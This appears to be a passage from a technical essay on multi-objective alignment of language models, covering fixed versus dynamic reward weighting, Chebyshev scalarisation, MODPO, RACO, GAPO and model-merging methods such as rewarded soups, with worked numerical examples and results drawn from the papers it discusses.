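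Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. They argue that a sum with fixed weights "provably fails to capture non-convex Pareto fronts", and that no fixed weighting can therefore find the best trade-offs when training language models. They are right about the geometry, as reply B shows, but their conclusion about training holds only if the front bends inwards, and their main experiments do not test whether it does.

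Lu and colleagues argue for an inward bend on the grounds that a model's scores depend on its parameters in a highly nonlinear way, but a nonlinear mapping can still produce a convex set of outcomes. For example, Jiang, Huang and Chen note that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is non-convex in the policy's probabilities but becomes convex when rewritten in terms of how often the policy visits each state and takes each action. Lu and colleagues cite two surveys for their claim, and in one of them Hayes and colleagues say that weighted sums are enough once policies can randomise.

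The experiments suggest that training was imperfect. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems to be accurate, brief and clear, and compared three fixed weightings with a method that adjusts the weights during training. The table shows the results with GRPO, averaged over the undominated checkpoints from each run.

| Weights on accuracy, brevity and clarity | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Clarity |
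|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 83.6% | 831 | 0.948 |
| Fixed at about a third each | 83.0% | 861 | 0.960 |
| Fixed at 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 83.5% | 842 | 0.950 |
| Adjusted during training | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 |

The model trained with adjusted weights did at least as well on every objective as each model trained with fixed weights. The proof at the start of this section shows that no policy can dominate one that maximises a sum with positive weights. So if the adjusted model really dominates the others, the fixed-weight models had not maximised their own sums, and better training with the same weights could have improved them, whatever the shape of the front. The three fixed weightings are also fairly similar, with every weight between a quarter and a half, so most possible weightings were not tried.

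Adjusting the weights brought only limited gains when the objectives were in real conflict. With Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, for example, shorter answers were consistently less accurate. Lu and colleagues suspect that pre-training had left no room for improvement, or that the models lacked the capacity to learn some of the objectives.

### Evenly spaced weights, unevenly spaced outcomes

Even if some weight produces each trade-off, that weight may be hard to find. The table shows the average scores in the three-reply example with a uniform reference model and β = 1, first for five evenly spaced weights and then for five weights chosen to space out the outcomes.

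| Even weights | Helpfulness, harmlessness | Adjusted weights | Helpfulness, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1, 8.9 | 0 | 1.1, 8.9 |
| 0.25 | 1.5, 8.4 | 0.4 | 2.7, 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 4.4, 5.4 | 0.5 | 4.4, 5.4 |
| 0.75 | 7.4, 2.5 | 0.6 | 6.1, 3.7 |
| 1 | 7.9, 2.1 | 1 | 7.9, 2.1 |

Raising the weight from 0 to 0.25 barely changes the model's behaviour, while raising it from 0.25 to 0.5 changes it nearly seven times as much.

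For a single prompt, Jiang, Huang and Chen derive how fast the outcome moves as the weight changes, again counting the KL penalty as part of each objective:

speed = (1/β) · √(w² + (1 − w)²) · Var(r₁ − r₂)

Var(r₁ − r₂) is the variance, across the model's own replies, of the gap between the two rewards. Near w = 0 the model almost always refuses, so the gap is nearly always −8 and its variance is small. Near w = 0.5 the model often gives A, with a gap of +6, and often gives C, with a gap of −8, so the variance is large and a small change in the weight shifts a lot of probability between A and C. With a lower β, most of the change happens over a narrower range of weights.

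Nobody knows this curve in advance for a real language model. SURF, the method of Jiang, Huang and Chen for two objectives, estimates it during training:

1. Start with evenly spaced weights and train a model for a while at each one.
2. Measure the distance between the outcomes of neighbouring weights, and add up the distances to get the length of the front.
3. Fit an increasing curve that gives, for each weight, the share of the front covered so far.
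4. Read off the weights at which that share takes evenly spaced values, such as 0%, 20% and 40%.
5. Continue training each model at its new weight, and repeat from step 2.

SURF averages each new curve with the old one so that noisy measurements don't change the weights too abruptly. In the language-model experiment, the new curve made up 30% of the average.

That experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, to summarise Reddit posts. One reward model scored summary quality and the other scored faithfulness to the facts. With the same amount of training per model, evenly spaced weights gave a hypervolume of 3.76 and SURF gave 4.03. SURF also lowered the ratio of the largest gap between neighbouring outcomes to the smallest from 5.89 to 2.93. But this ratio varied widely between test batches, with a standard deviation of 5.35 for SURF. The standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average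 is a steadier measure, and it fell from 0.65 to 0.30.

With SURF, a user could also ask for the point 30% of the way along the front instead of setting a weight of 0.3, and the fitted curve would supply the weight. The scale of the rewards still matters because SURF measures distance in raw reward space. If one reward has a much larger scale than the other, points evenly spaced along the front will be evenly spaced mainly on that reward.

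### Nonlinear rules that select the compromise

A developer who wants every user to receive B can replace the weighted sum with a rule that penalises a large shortfall on any one objective. Chebyshev scalarisation starts from an ideal point z, which combines the best available score on each objective. It then chooses the reply with the smallest value of:

max over i of w_i·(z_i − r_i)

In the example, the ideal point is (8, 9). A falls short of it by (0, 7), B by (4, 4) and C by (7, 0). At equal weights, the largest weighted shortfalls are 3.5, 2 and 3.5, so B wins. B wins for any helpfulness weight between 4/11 and 7/11 (about 0.36 and 0.64). The weights no longer act as an exchange rate between rewards, because only the largest weighted shortfall counts.

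This also creates ties that a sum with positive weights would avoid. At equal weights, a reply scoring (4, 7) would tie with B because both fall short by 4 on helpfulness, even though (4, 7) is clearly better. Grand-Clément gives a similar example for the rule that maximises the lowest score, where (1, 1) ties with (1, 2).

Because the maximum depends on one objective at a time, training can also jump between objectives. Smooth Chebyshev scalarisation replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation:

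μ · log( exp(w₁(z₁ − r₁)/μ) + … + exp(w_M(z_M − r_M)/μ) )

A small μ gives nearly the same ranking as the ordinary Chebyshev rule, and a large μ gives nearly the same ranking as the weighted sum. The table compares the rules at equal weights.

| Rule | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (higher is better) | 5 | 4.5 | 5 | A and C |
| Chebyshev (lower is better) | 3.5 | 2 | 3.5 | B |
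| Smooth Chebyshev, μ = 1 (lower is better) | 3.53 | 2.69 | 3.53 | B |
| Smooth Chebyshev, μ = 10 (lower is better) | 8.83 | 8.93 | 8.83 | A and C |

With a nonlinear rule, it matters whether the developer scores each reply or the average of many replies. An even mix of A and C averages (4.5, 5.5), which is 3.5 below the ideal on each objective. If the developer applies the Chebyshev rule to averages, the mix scores 1.75 and B scores 2. Lower scores are better, so the rule selects the mix and users get extreme replies again. If the developer applies the rule to each reply separately, A and C each score 3.5, so the rule selects B. A weighted sum gives the same result whether the developer scores before or after averaging.

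The evidence on how well such rules work in training is mixed. In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a set of simulated city-planning problems in which a policy divides resources among competing demands. They trained the policy with PPO, using the scalarised score as the reward and the best scores seen so far as the ideal point. They found that smooth Chebyshev gave the most robust hypervolume on highly non-convex fronts of the rules they tried, which included ordinary Chebyshev, but they gave no figures for that comparison.

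In their main results with this rule, the policy reached the full ideal hypervolume on the simplest problem, but only 28% and 30% on two hard problems with non-convex fronts. Those were still the best scores of the four training methods they compared. They ran the trained policies without randomness, so the policies could not fill gaps by mixing, as a language model can.

Ambadkar and colleagues had less success with nonlinear rules in their robot experiments. They tried four ways of adding nonlinearity to PPO, including weights based on Nash bargaining, which favour the objectives that have gained least over a baseline, and a log-sum-exp formula similar to smooth Chebyshev. They describe all four as unstable or ineffective but give no numerical results. They argue that PPO's clipping limit suits fixed weights, whereas these methods change the effective weights from one batch to the next.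 With log-sum-exp, strong nonlinearity concentrated each update on one objective, and weak nonlinearity was almost the same as a weighted sum.

The two findings are compatible because the methods apply the nonlinearity at different points. Jiang, Wang and colleagues applied it to the reward, so PPO then had an ordinary single reward to maximise. Ambadkar and colleagues put the log-sum-exp formula inside PPO's objective, after clipping. Their formula may also not behave like Chebyshev. They say it emphasises the objective doing worst, but this is true only if the quantities inside it are losses to minimise. Elsewhere in their paper the same symbol stands for a gain to maximise, and a smooth maximum of gains emphasises the objective doing best.

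Neither study trained a language model. Using the Chebyshev rule on one would bring back the problem of scale, because a developer would have to estimate the ideal point from sampled replies, and one unusually high score could change which replies rank highest.

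## What happens when the weights are fixed before training?

In multi-objective RLHF, the developer first fits a separate reward model for each objective, then chooses the weights w and runs ordinary RLHF on the weighted sum. For a different w, the developer keeps the reward models but trains the language model again from the reference model. With perfect training, the user's weights determine the outcome once β and the reward scales are set.

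### An early case: Fine-Grained RLHF

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained T5-large, a small language model, to write paragraph-long answers to factual questions from supplied passages. Annotators marked three kinds of error in the model's answers, and each kind had its own reward model:

- **Relevance:** +1 for each part of a sentence that is free of irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, and −1 for each part that is not.
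- **Factuality:** +1 for each sentence without a false or unverifiable claim, and −1 for each sentence with one.
- **Completeness:** a single score for the whole answer.

Wu and colleagues chose the weights themselves rather than letting users choose them. Their main model used 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. To show that the weights could customise a model, they then varied only the relevance weight and named the resulting models after the length of their answers. The percentages in the table are the shares of text that the reward models classified as free of error.

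| Model | Relevance weight | Relevant parts | Factual sentences | Completeness score | Length relative to medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 76% |
| Medium | 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 100% |
| Long | 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 111% |

Relevance rose and fell with its weight, but factuality and completeness also changed a lot, even though their weights stayed the same. Wu and colleagues suggest that the relevance reward penalises background information. A model trained with a high relevance weight therefore answers directly, quotes less from the passages and makes more factual errors. When they removed the relevance reward, the model copied large amounts of text from the passages, and its answers became about 76% longer.

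The weights also don't show the rewards' relative importance, because some rewards are given more often than others. Relevance is scored for each part of a sentence, factuality for each sentence, and completeness once per answer. An error-free answer with three sentences of two parts each earns 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 for relevance and 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for factuality, so relevance contributes more despite its lower weight.

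### MODPO: the same optimum without reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is expensive and often unstable. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, extended DPO to several objectives to avoid it. Their method, multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), starts from the same closed-form solution as DPO, with the weighted sum as the reward:

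w₁r₁(x,y) + … + w_M r_M(x,y) = β·log(π_w(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x)

Now pick one objective, k, for which the developer has human comparisons, and solve for its reward:

r_k(x,y) = (1/w_k)·[ β·log(π_w(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x) − Σ_{i≠k} w_i r_i(x,y) ]

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the gap in r_k between the preferred response y₁ and the rejected response y₂, so the Z(x) term cancels as it does in DPO. Two gaps remain:

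Δ = β·log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β·log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))

m = Σ_{i≠k} w_i·(r_i(x,y₁) − r_i(x,y₂))

The loss is then:

−log σ( (Δ − m)/w_k )

Δ is the quantity inside the ordinary DPO loss. The margin m accounts for the other objectives. When w_k = 1 and the other weights are zero, m is zero and the formula reduces to DPO.

For example, suppose the comparisons are about helpfulness, and helpfulness and harmlessness have equal weights. Response y₁ is one point more helpful than y₂, so 73% of annotators prefer it, but it scores two points lower for harmlessness. The margin is 0.5 × (−2) = −1. The average loss over annotators is lowest when (Δ + 1)/0.5 = 1, which gives Δ = −0.5. This equals the gap in the weighted sum, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2). Training therefore makes the more helpful response less likely relative to y₂, even though the comparisons are only about helpfulness.

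The user's weights therefore determine the optimum, as they do in multi-objective RLHF. The developer first trains reward models for every objective except k, then trains one language model per weight vector on the comparisons for objective k. If no objective has comparisons, the developer can label pairs of responses at random and put all the real rewards in the margin. Either response in a pair is equally likely to be labelled as preferred, so the random labels don't affect the optimum.

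### Why a small weight makes MODPO unstable

The loss divides by w_k, so it becomes very steep when w_k is small. Its slope with respect to Δ has size (1/w_k)·σ(−(Δ − m)/w_k), which determines how strongly one comparison affects the model's update. The table shows this slope just below and just above the margin.

| Weight w_k | Slope when Δ is 0.1 below m | Slope when Δ is 0.1 above m |
|---|---|---|
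| 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 7.31 | 2.69 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.005 |

At w_k = 0.5 the two pushes are nearly equal. At w_k = 0.01 a comparison produces either a huge update or almost none, and a tiny change in the model switches it from one to the other. Imperfect reward models also cause errors in the margin, and an error of 0.1 there becomes an error of 10 inside σ. An optimiser that rescales gradients can compensate for their overall size but not for this switching. At w_k = 0 the loss is undefined.

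Zhou and colleagues argue that MODPO is about as stable as DPO, and their training curves for the two methods look alike. But when Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used MODPO as a baseline with GPT-2 in *COS-DPO*, they found training unstable because of the 1/w_k factor, especially when w_k was near zero, and the results were less competitive. They suspect that adapting the model by tuning a prompt prefix also interfered with MODPO.

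The range of weights may explain part of the disagreement. In their main experiments, Zhou and colleagues never trained with a w_k between 0 and 0.1. For a helpfulness weight of zero, they used the harmlessness model from the first stage. A developer who has comparisons for both of two objectives can also avoid the problem by choosing the objective with the larger weight as k, which keeps w_k at 0.5 or above. Performance was similar when Zhou and colleagues swapped the roles of helpfulness and harmlessness.

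### How MODPO performed

To test safety alignment, Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset that labels responses to provocative prompts separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. In one experiment they replaced the human labels with choices made by two existing reward models, so they could score the results by the same standard that produced the labels. MODPO's front was at least as good as multi-objective RLHF's at both β = 0.1 and β = 0.5. MODPO did better on helpfulness and slightly worse on harmlessness, perhaps because reinforcement learning easily produces refusals, which are harmless. MODPO's lead was larger at β = 0.5, but its models also drifted somewhat further from the reference model.

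MODPO again had the better front with the original human labels, when GPT-3.5 judged helpfulness and GPT-4 judged harmlessness. For long answers, Zhou and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on the data from Wu and colleagues, combining overall human preference with relevance, factuality or completeness. MODPO outperformed multi-objective RLHF at similar KL divergence in all three cases. The evidence for long answers is weaker, because the reward models that scored the answers had also guided the training. Some models with a low weight on overall preference learned to copy the passages, which avoids factual errors and omissions without producing a better answer.

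On the safety task, training one language model took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with multi-objective RLHF. On long answers, it took 9.4 with MODPO and 34.0 with multi-objective RLHF. The claimed threefold reduction in GPU hours is based on these figures and applies to each weight vector.

### When gradients conflict

With either method, a training step can improve one objective while making another worse. The gradient of a loss gives how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, and training moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. Two gradients conflict when they point in partly opposite directions, so that a step based on one gradient alone increases the other loss.

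Suppose a model that writes summaries has only two parameters. The gradient is (2, 1) for the quality loss and (−4, 1) for the brevity loss. Lowering the first parameter improves quality and harms brevity, while lowering the second improves both. With weights of 0.8 on quality and 0.2 on brevity, the weighted gradient is:

0.8·(2, 1) + 0.2·(−4, 1) = (0.8, 1)

For a small step, each loss falls in proportion to the dot product of its own gradient and the combined gradient. Quality loss falls by 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 1 = 2.6 units, while brevity loss rises by 4 × 0.8 − 1 × 1 = 2.2 units. A step along the second parameter alone would have reduced both losses.

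Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, adapted an existing remedy called conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad). It corrects the weighted gradient towards the direction that most improves whichever objective would gain least. A constant c between 0 and 1 limits the size of the correction relative to the weighted gradient. Their method, RACO, works on human comparisons without reward models:

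1. Compute a DPO loss and its gradient for each objective, and form the weighted gradient.
2. Find the mixture of gradients that CAGrad would add as a correction.
3. Cap each objective's share of the mixture at the user's weight for that objective.
4. Rescale the capped mixture to the length set by c, add it to the weighted gradient and take the step.

In the example, with c = 0.8, CAGrad gives quality a share of 0.46 and brevity a share of 0.54. RACO caps the brevity share at 0.2. The table compares the resulting steps. A negative number means that the loss rises.

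| Method | Combined gradient | Fall in quality loss | Fall in brevity loss | Fall in weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | (0.80, 1.00) | 2.60 | −2.20 | 1.64 |
| CAGrad | (0.00, 1.64) | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| RACO | (0.98, 2.01) | 3.97 | −1.91 | 2.79 |

CAGrad improves both objectives equally, although the user cares four times as much about quality as about brevity. RACO keeps the priority on quality, but brevity still gets worse. The cap preserves the user's weights but removes some of the protection against conflict. Chen and colleagues prove that, with two objectives, the cap never reduces the guaranteed improvement in the weighted loss at each step and usually increases it.

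### Do the weights still determine the outcome in RACO?

Chen and colleagues also prove that, under standard smoothness conditions, RACO can settle only at points where the weighted sum of the DPO losses has zero gradient. The user's weights therefore still determine where training can end, while RACO's corrections affect the path it takes. A large network can have many such points, so different paths may produce different models.

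The weights here also apply to losses rather than rewards. In the earlier pair of responses, y₁ was one point more helpful and two points less harmless. If many annotators compare the pair on each objective, 73% prefer y₁ for helpfulness and 12% prefer it for harmlessness. Weighting the two DPO losses equally averages these percentages to 43%, which corresponds to Δ = −0.30, whereas the weighted sum of rewards gives −0.5. If y₁ were ten points less harmless, the weighted sum would give −4.5, but the weighted losses would give only −0.55, because the share of annotators preferring y₁ for harmlessness can't fall below zero. Weighting losses equally can therefore penalize an extremely harmful response much less than weighting rewards equally.

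Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts. In 60% of the 92,858 training pairs, the better summary was the longer one. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all the methods improved the Llama model's quality, but only RACO also improved its conciseness. When the researchers varied the weights from 0.2 to 0.8, RACO had the outermost front on both models. Without the cap, CAGrad gave too large a correction to the less important objective, and the cap helped most at the extreme weights.

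On BeaverTails, GPT-5.1 judged the responses and was instructed to put harmlessness first. At a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO beat the two baselines in 53% to 77% of comparisons across four models. At 0.2, where harmlessness had the most weight, its win rate fell as low as 43% because it gave up a little harmlessness for a lot more helpfulness. The constant c also needed tuning, from 0.4 for some models to 0.8 for others. On summaries, a larger c slightly improved quality and made the text longer, so the trade-off depended on c as well as on the weights.

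### GAPO: balancing gradients with and without weights

*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced GAPO, which builds on multiple-gradient descent. That older method steps along the shortest weighted average of the objectives' gradients. The step improves every objective unless that average has zero length, in which case no small step can improve them all at once.

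In the two-parameter example, the shortest weighted average of the gradients is two-thirds of the quality gradient plus one-third of the brevity gradient, or (0, 1). Both losses fall by one unit. The method calculates the two-thirds from the gradients and does not use the user's weight of 0.8.

Equal progress is a drawback when one objective is nearly finished and another has far to go. GAPO therefore divides each gradient by its length, or by the square of its length, before finding the shortest average. Dividing by the length makes each objective improve in proportion to the length of its original gradient, so brevity improves 1.8 times as fast as quality in the example. The user's weights still have no influence.

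Li and colleagues tested GAPO on Mistral-7B with PKU-SafeRLHF, another dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They scored the trained model with the same reward models that guided its training.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| PPO on helpfulness alone | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| PPO on harmlessness alone | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| Multiple-gradient descent | 7.34 | 5.94 |
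| GAPO, dividing by length | 7.48 | 7.92 |

GAPO found a good compromise, but users can't choose a different one. A second version, P-GAPO, lets them set the weights. It divides each gradient by its length, then takes the weighted sum. It no longer searches for a step that improves every objective. In the example, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would improve quality by 1.45 units and worsen brevity by 1.68.

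Dividing each gradient by its length also changes what the weights mean. With two objectives, both normalised gradients have length 1, so the one with the smaller weight can never cancel out the other. With exact gradients and small steps, the objective with the larger weight keeps improving until it reaches its own optimum, however much the other gets worse. The weights then control the direction of each update, and the final trade-off depends partly on when training stops. Noisy gradients will weaken this effect in practice.

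P-GAPO mostly gave better trade-offs than multi-objective RLHF at helpfulness weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and slightly worse ones at 0.2 and 0.8. Li and colleagues attribute the worse results to the simplicity of the weighted sum, which directly pursues the main objective when one weight dominates. They also acknowledge that the field has no widely used test of whether a model's responses match the weights a user requested.

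### Changing the weights during training

Lu and colleagues' dynamic reward weighting, whose GRPO results appear in the previous section, has two versions that handle the user's weights very differently.

The hypervolume-guided version keeps them. After each training step, it scores the model on a validation set and measures how much the new result adds to the hypervolume of the best results so far. It then multiplies every weighted sum in the next step by:

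0.5 + 1.5·tanh(increase in hypervolume)

The factor is 0.5 when the model has made no progress and approaches 2 when it has made a lot. Because it is the same for every response, it leaves the relative weights of the objectives unchanged and makes successful steps count for more. With standard GRPO it should have no effect on the advantages, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any common factor.

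The results only loosely fit this explanation. With REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm in which the factor does matter, the guided models had better average accuracy, brevity and clarity than the fixed-weight models at two of the three weightings. At equal weights, accuracy fell from 79.8% to 78.8% and clarity also fell. With GRPO, the guided models did better on every objective at one of the three weightings and had mixed results at the other two, which may just be variation between runs.

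The gradient-based version is meant for cases where nobody has stated any preferences. It starts from equal weights and updates them at every step:

1. Compute the gradient of each objective.
2. Give each objective an influence score, the product of its gradient with the sum of all the gradients.
3. Multiply each weight by an exponential of its influence score, then rescale the weights to sum to one.

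An objective gains weight if its gradient is large or if improving it also helps the others. In the two-parameter example, the influence scores are −2 for quality and 10 for brevity. If training started from the user's weights of 0.8 for quality and 0.2 for brevity, and multiplied each score by 0.1 before taking the exponential, a single update would change the weights to 0.55 and 0.45. The starting weights remain a factor in all later weights, but the gradients can outweigh them, so the user's weights no longer determine the outcome.

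In the mathematics experiments, the weight on brevity soon fell from 0.33 to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. The model quickly learned to be brief, while its accuracy kept improving throughout training. With REINFORCE, the adjusted weights gave 80.2% accuracy with 1,202 tokens per answer, while the most accurate fixed weighting gave 76.4% with 1,375 tokens. With RLOO, a related algorithm, the adjusted weights gave shorter and clearer answers than any fixed weighting, but accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 83.0% for the fixed weighting that put the least weight on accuracy. Across the three algorithms, models trained with adjusted weights reached their best trade-offs about 6 training steps sooner, out of roughly 70.

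## Can models trained for single objectives be merged to match the weights?

Rewarded soups, the method of Rame and colleagues, replaces the separate run for each weight vector with three steps:

1. Make a copy of the same pre-trained model for each objective, and train each copy with reinforcement learning on its own reward. This gives experts with parameters θ₁, …, θ_M.
2. Choose mixing coefficients λ₁, …, λ_M that are non-negative and sum to one.
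3. Average the experts parameter by parameter, θ = λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Mθ_M, and use the result as an ordinary model.

If a parameter is 0.2 in the helpfulness expert and 0.6 in the harmlessness expert, merging them with coefficients of 0.75 and 0.25 sets it to 0.3. Merging requires no further training, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than a single expert. But a network's output is a highly nonlinear function of its parameters, so there is no general reason to expect the average of two good models to be good.

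### The two working hypotheses

Let R_k(θ) be the average score on objective k of a model with parameters θ. Rame and colleagues base the method on two hypotheses, which they test experimentally and prove only in simplified cases.

**Linear mode connectivity** requires that, for every objective k and every choice of coefficients:

R_k(λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Mθ_M) ≥ λ₁R_k(θ₁) + … + λ_M R_k(θ_M)

The right-hand side is the average score if the developer picked expert i with probability λ_i for each request. The merged model must score at least as high as this random mixture on every objective.

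**Pareto optimality** requires that the set of merged models

{ λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Mθ_M : λ_i ≥ 0, λ₁ + … + λ_M = 1 }

contains a model for every point on the Pareto front. If so, then for any preference weights w, some choice of λ gives a merged model that maximises the weighted sum. The hypothesis does not tell us which λ.

Linear mode connectivity is a much weaker condition. With two objectives, it requires only that the merged models score on or above the straight line between the two experts' scores. Merged models can meet this condition and still score well below a model trained on the weighted sum.

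### Why the experts need a shared starting point

Two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order. For example, a network with two hidden units can output x by computing max(0, x) − max(0, −x). Its input parameters are (1, −1) and its output parameters are also (1, −1). Swapping the units changes both pairs to (−1, 1), and the network still outputs x. But averaging the two versions sets every parameter to zero, so the merged network outputs 0 for every input.

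Networks trained from scratch can differ in this way, and linear mode connectivity fails for them. Rame and colleagues note that attempts to reorder the units of such networks before averaging have had only moderate success. Fine-tuning from the same pre-trained model keeps the experts close together, so corresponding parameters still have similar functions. Lee and colleagues therefore list the same architecture and starting point as requirements of the method.

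Closeness also explains why averaging the experts' parameters can combine their abilities. For two nearby experts, a first-order approximation shows that the merged network's output is close to the average of their outputs, with an error that shrinks with the square of the distance between them. Averaging the outputs directly, which is similar to the decoding methods in the next section, worked better in an image-captioning test but doubled the computation needed to run the model.

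Merged models still gave good trade-offs when Rame and colleagues doubled the number of training steps for news summaries and image captions, even though longer training might be expected to push the experts too far apart.

### Should the mixing coefficients equal the preference weights?

The simplest way to serve a user is to set λ = w. The alternative is to try several values of λ on validation prompts and keep the one with the highest weighted sum, which needs no training. With two objectives, the developer can score 11 merged models once and use their average scores to find the best of the 11 for any w.

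A simplified model shows when the two approaches differ. Suppose each reward falls off quadratically around its own expert:

R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − η_i·‖θ − θ_i‖²

Here η_i measures how sharply reward i falls as the parameters move away from expert i. The weighted sum is highest where its gradient is zero:

Σ w_i η_i (θ − θ_i) = 0, so θ = Σ w_i η_i θ_i / Σ w_i η_i

The best model is therefore an average of the experts in which each coefficient λ_i is proportional to w_i·η_i. For two equally weighted rewards with η = (1, 4), the best coefficients are 0.2 and 0.8. Setting λ = w is optimal for all weights only when the η_i are equal, meaning that every reward falls off equally sharply.

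This changes what a weight means. Multiplying the first reward by ten leaves its peak where it was but raises η₁ from 1 to 10, so the best coefficients become 0.71 and 0.29. A soup with λ = w stays at an even mix. Its weights state how much of each expert goes into the model, and no longer act as an exchange rate between rewards. (With a KL penalty, rescaling a reward also moves its expert.)

In a real network, a reward falls off more sharply along some parameters than along others. Each parameter then needs its own mixing coefficient, but a soup has only one per expert. Rame and colleagues bound the resulting loss for two rewards, assuming that each parameter affects the rewards independently. Let κ be the largest ratio between the two rewards' sharpness for any single parameter. Suppose that swapping one expert for the other costs Δ points on either reward. Even with the best λ, the weighted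 sum then falls short of its maximum by at most:

w₁²w₂²(κ − 1)²·Δ / (w₁w₂(κ − 1)² + κ)

At equal weights, this is zero for κ = 1, 0.03Δ for κ = 2 and 0.17Δ for κ = 10, and it never exceeds 0.25Δ. The analysis applies only while the experts are close enough for the quadratic approximation to hold.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example with two parameters, x and y:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

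r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The experts are at (1, 1) and (3, −1). At equal weights the optimum is (2, −0.6), where the weighted sum is −2.6. Setting λ = w gives (2, 0) and a weighted sum of −3.5. The best λ puts 0.71 on the second expert and gives −2.86. Selecting λ on validation data would therefore recover most of the loss, but no soup of these experts reaches the optimum, because the optimal x is an even mix of the two experts and the optimal y puts 80% on the second. Both rewards are concave, so linear mode connectivity holds in this example even though Pareto optimality fails.

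### How rewarded soups performed

Rame and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B with PPO to write one-sentence summaries. One reward model scored completeness and the other scored faithfulness to the source. They compared soups of the two experts with separate models trained on different weightings of the rewards. Their version of hypervolume is the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better.

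| Task | Rewarded soups, two training runs | Separate run for each weighting |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |

The merged models were about 8% worse than joint training on news and 1% better on Reddit posts, and they needed far less training. Rame and colleagues suggest that merged models sometimes beat joint training on the same rewards because averaging also smooths out some of the noise in individual runs.

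They also tested LLaMA-7B on technical questions, film reviews and assistant dialogue. The reward models for these tasks all judged whether a response was adequate, and differed mainly in architecture and training. The results show that merging works for similar rewards, but they are weak evidence about whether it works for rewards that conflict, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

They tested ways to choose λ on image captioning, with two rewards that measure word overlap with human captions. Setting λ = w and selecting λ on held-out data both came close to the best available result. Joint training beat the soups when one of the rewards was METEOR, a metric that also accepts synonyms. METEOR conflicted more with the other metrics, since training on it alone had worsened their scores. An image generator's results also got worse when they added a reward for unsafe content that was inversely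 related to image quality.

This pattern fits the theory. Opposed rewards push the experts' parameters further apart, which can break linear mode connectivity. Such rewards also tend to differ more in sharpness, which loosens the bound. Rame and colleagues accept that soups will probably do worse when rewards are directly opposed.

### Personalized Soups and human judges

In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) used merging to adapt a model to each user's preferences. They defined three pairs of opposite preferences: answers for a schoolchild or a PhD student, concise or thorough answers, and a friendly or unfriendly style. A user picks one from each pair, which gives eight possible combinations. Starting from the 7-billion-parameter Tulu model, they trained a separate model for each of the six preferences, using comparisons supplied by GPT-4. They then merged the three models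 that matched the user's choices.

The main competitor was a single model trained on all eight combinations, with the chosen preferences written in its prompt. Judges compared the methods on 50 prompts for each combination, deciding which response better suited each of the three preferences. The table shows each method's average win rate against the others, ignoring ties.

| Method | GPT-4 as judge | Human judges |
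|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.0% | 42.4% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.6% | 46.7% |
| Starting model with preferences in the prompt | 51.7% | 44.7% |
| Imitation of preferred responses | 53.0% | 52.2% |
| Joint training on all combinations | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| Personalized Soups | 55.2% | 55.3% |

In direct comparisons, soups beat joint training 53% of the time according to GPT-4, but only 44% of the time according to the 24 crowdworkers. With at most 400 comparisons per pair of methods, the 53% could easily be due to chance. I give more weight to the human result, because GPT-4 had also labelled the training data.

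The advantage of soups is that they make it easier to add preferences. When Jang and colleagues added sassy and sarcastic styles, the number of combinations rose to 16. They had to retrain the joint model on all of them, while the soup needed only two new experts. GPT-4 preferred the soups in 59% of the new comparisons. Humans did not evaluate this extension.

Jang and colleagues did not test the hardest merges, such as averaging the concise expert with the thorough one, because no user asked for both preferences in an opposing pair. Each preference was also either on or off, so the results do not show whether changing a weight from 0.3 to 0.4 has the right effect.

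### Bone Soups: experts trained on mixed rewards

For opposed rewards, Rame and colleagues suggested combining soups with training on several rewards at once. Xie and colleagues do this in Bone Soups:

1. Train one expert per objective on a weighted sum of all the rewards. Each expert's main objective gets a weight b, and the other objectives share 1 − b equally.
2. Write the experts' training weights as the columns of a matrix B.
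3. Given a user's weights w, solve w = Bλ, which gives λ = B⁻¹w.
4. Merge the experts with these coefficients.

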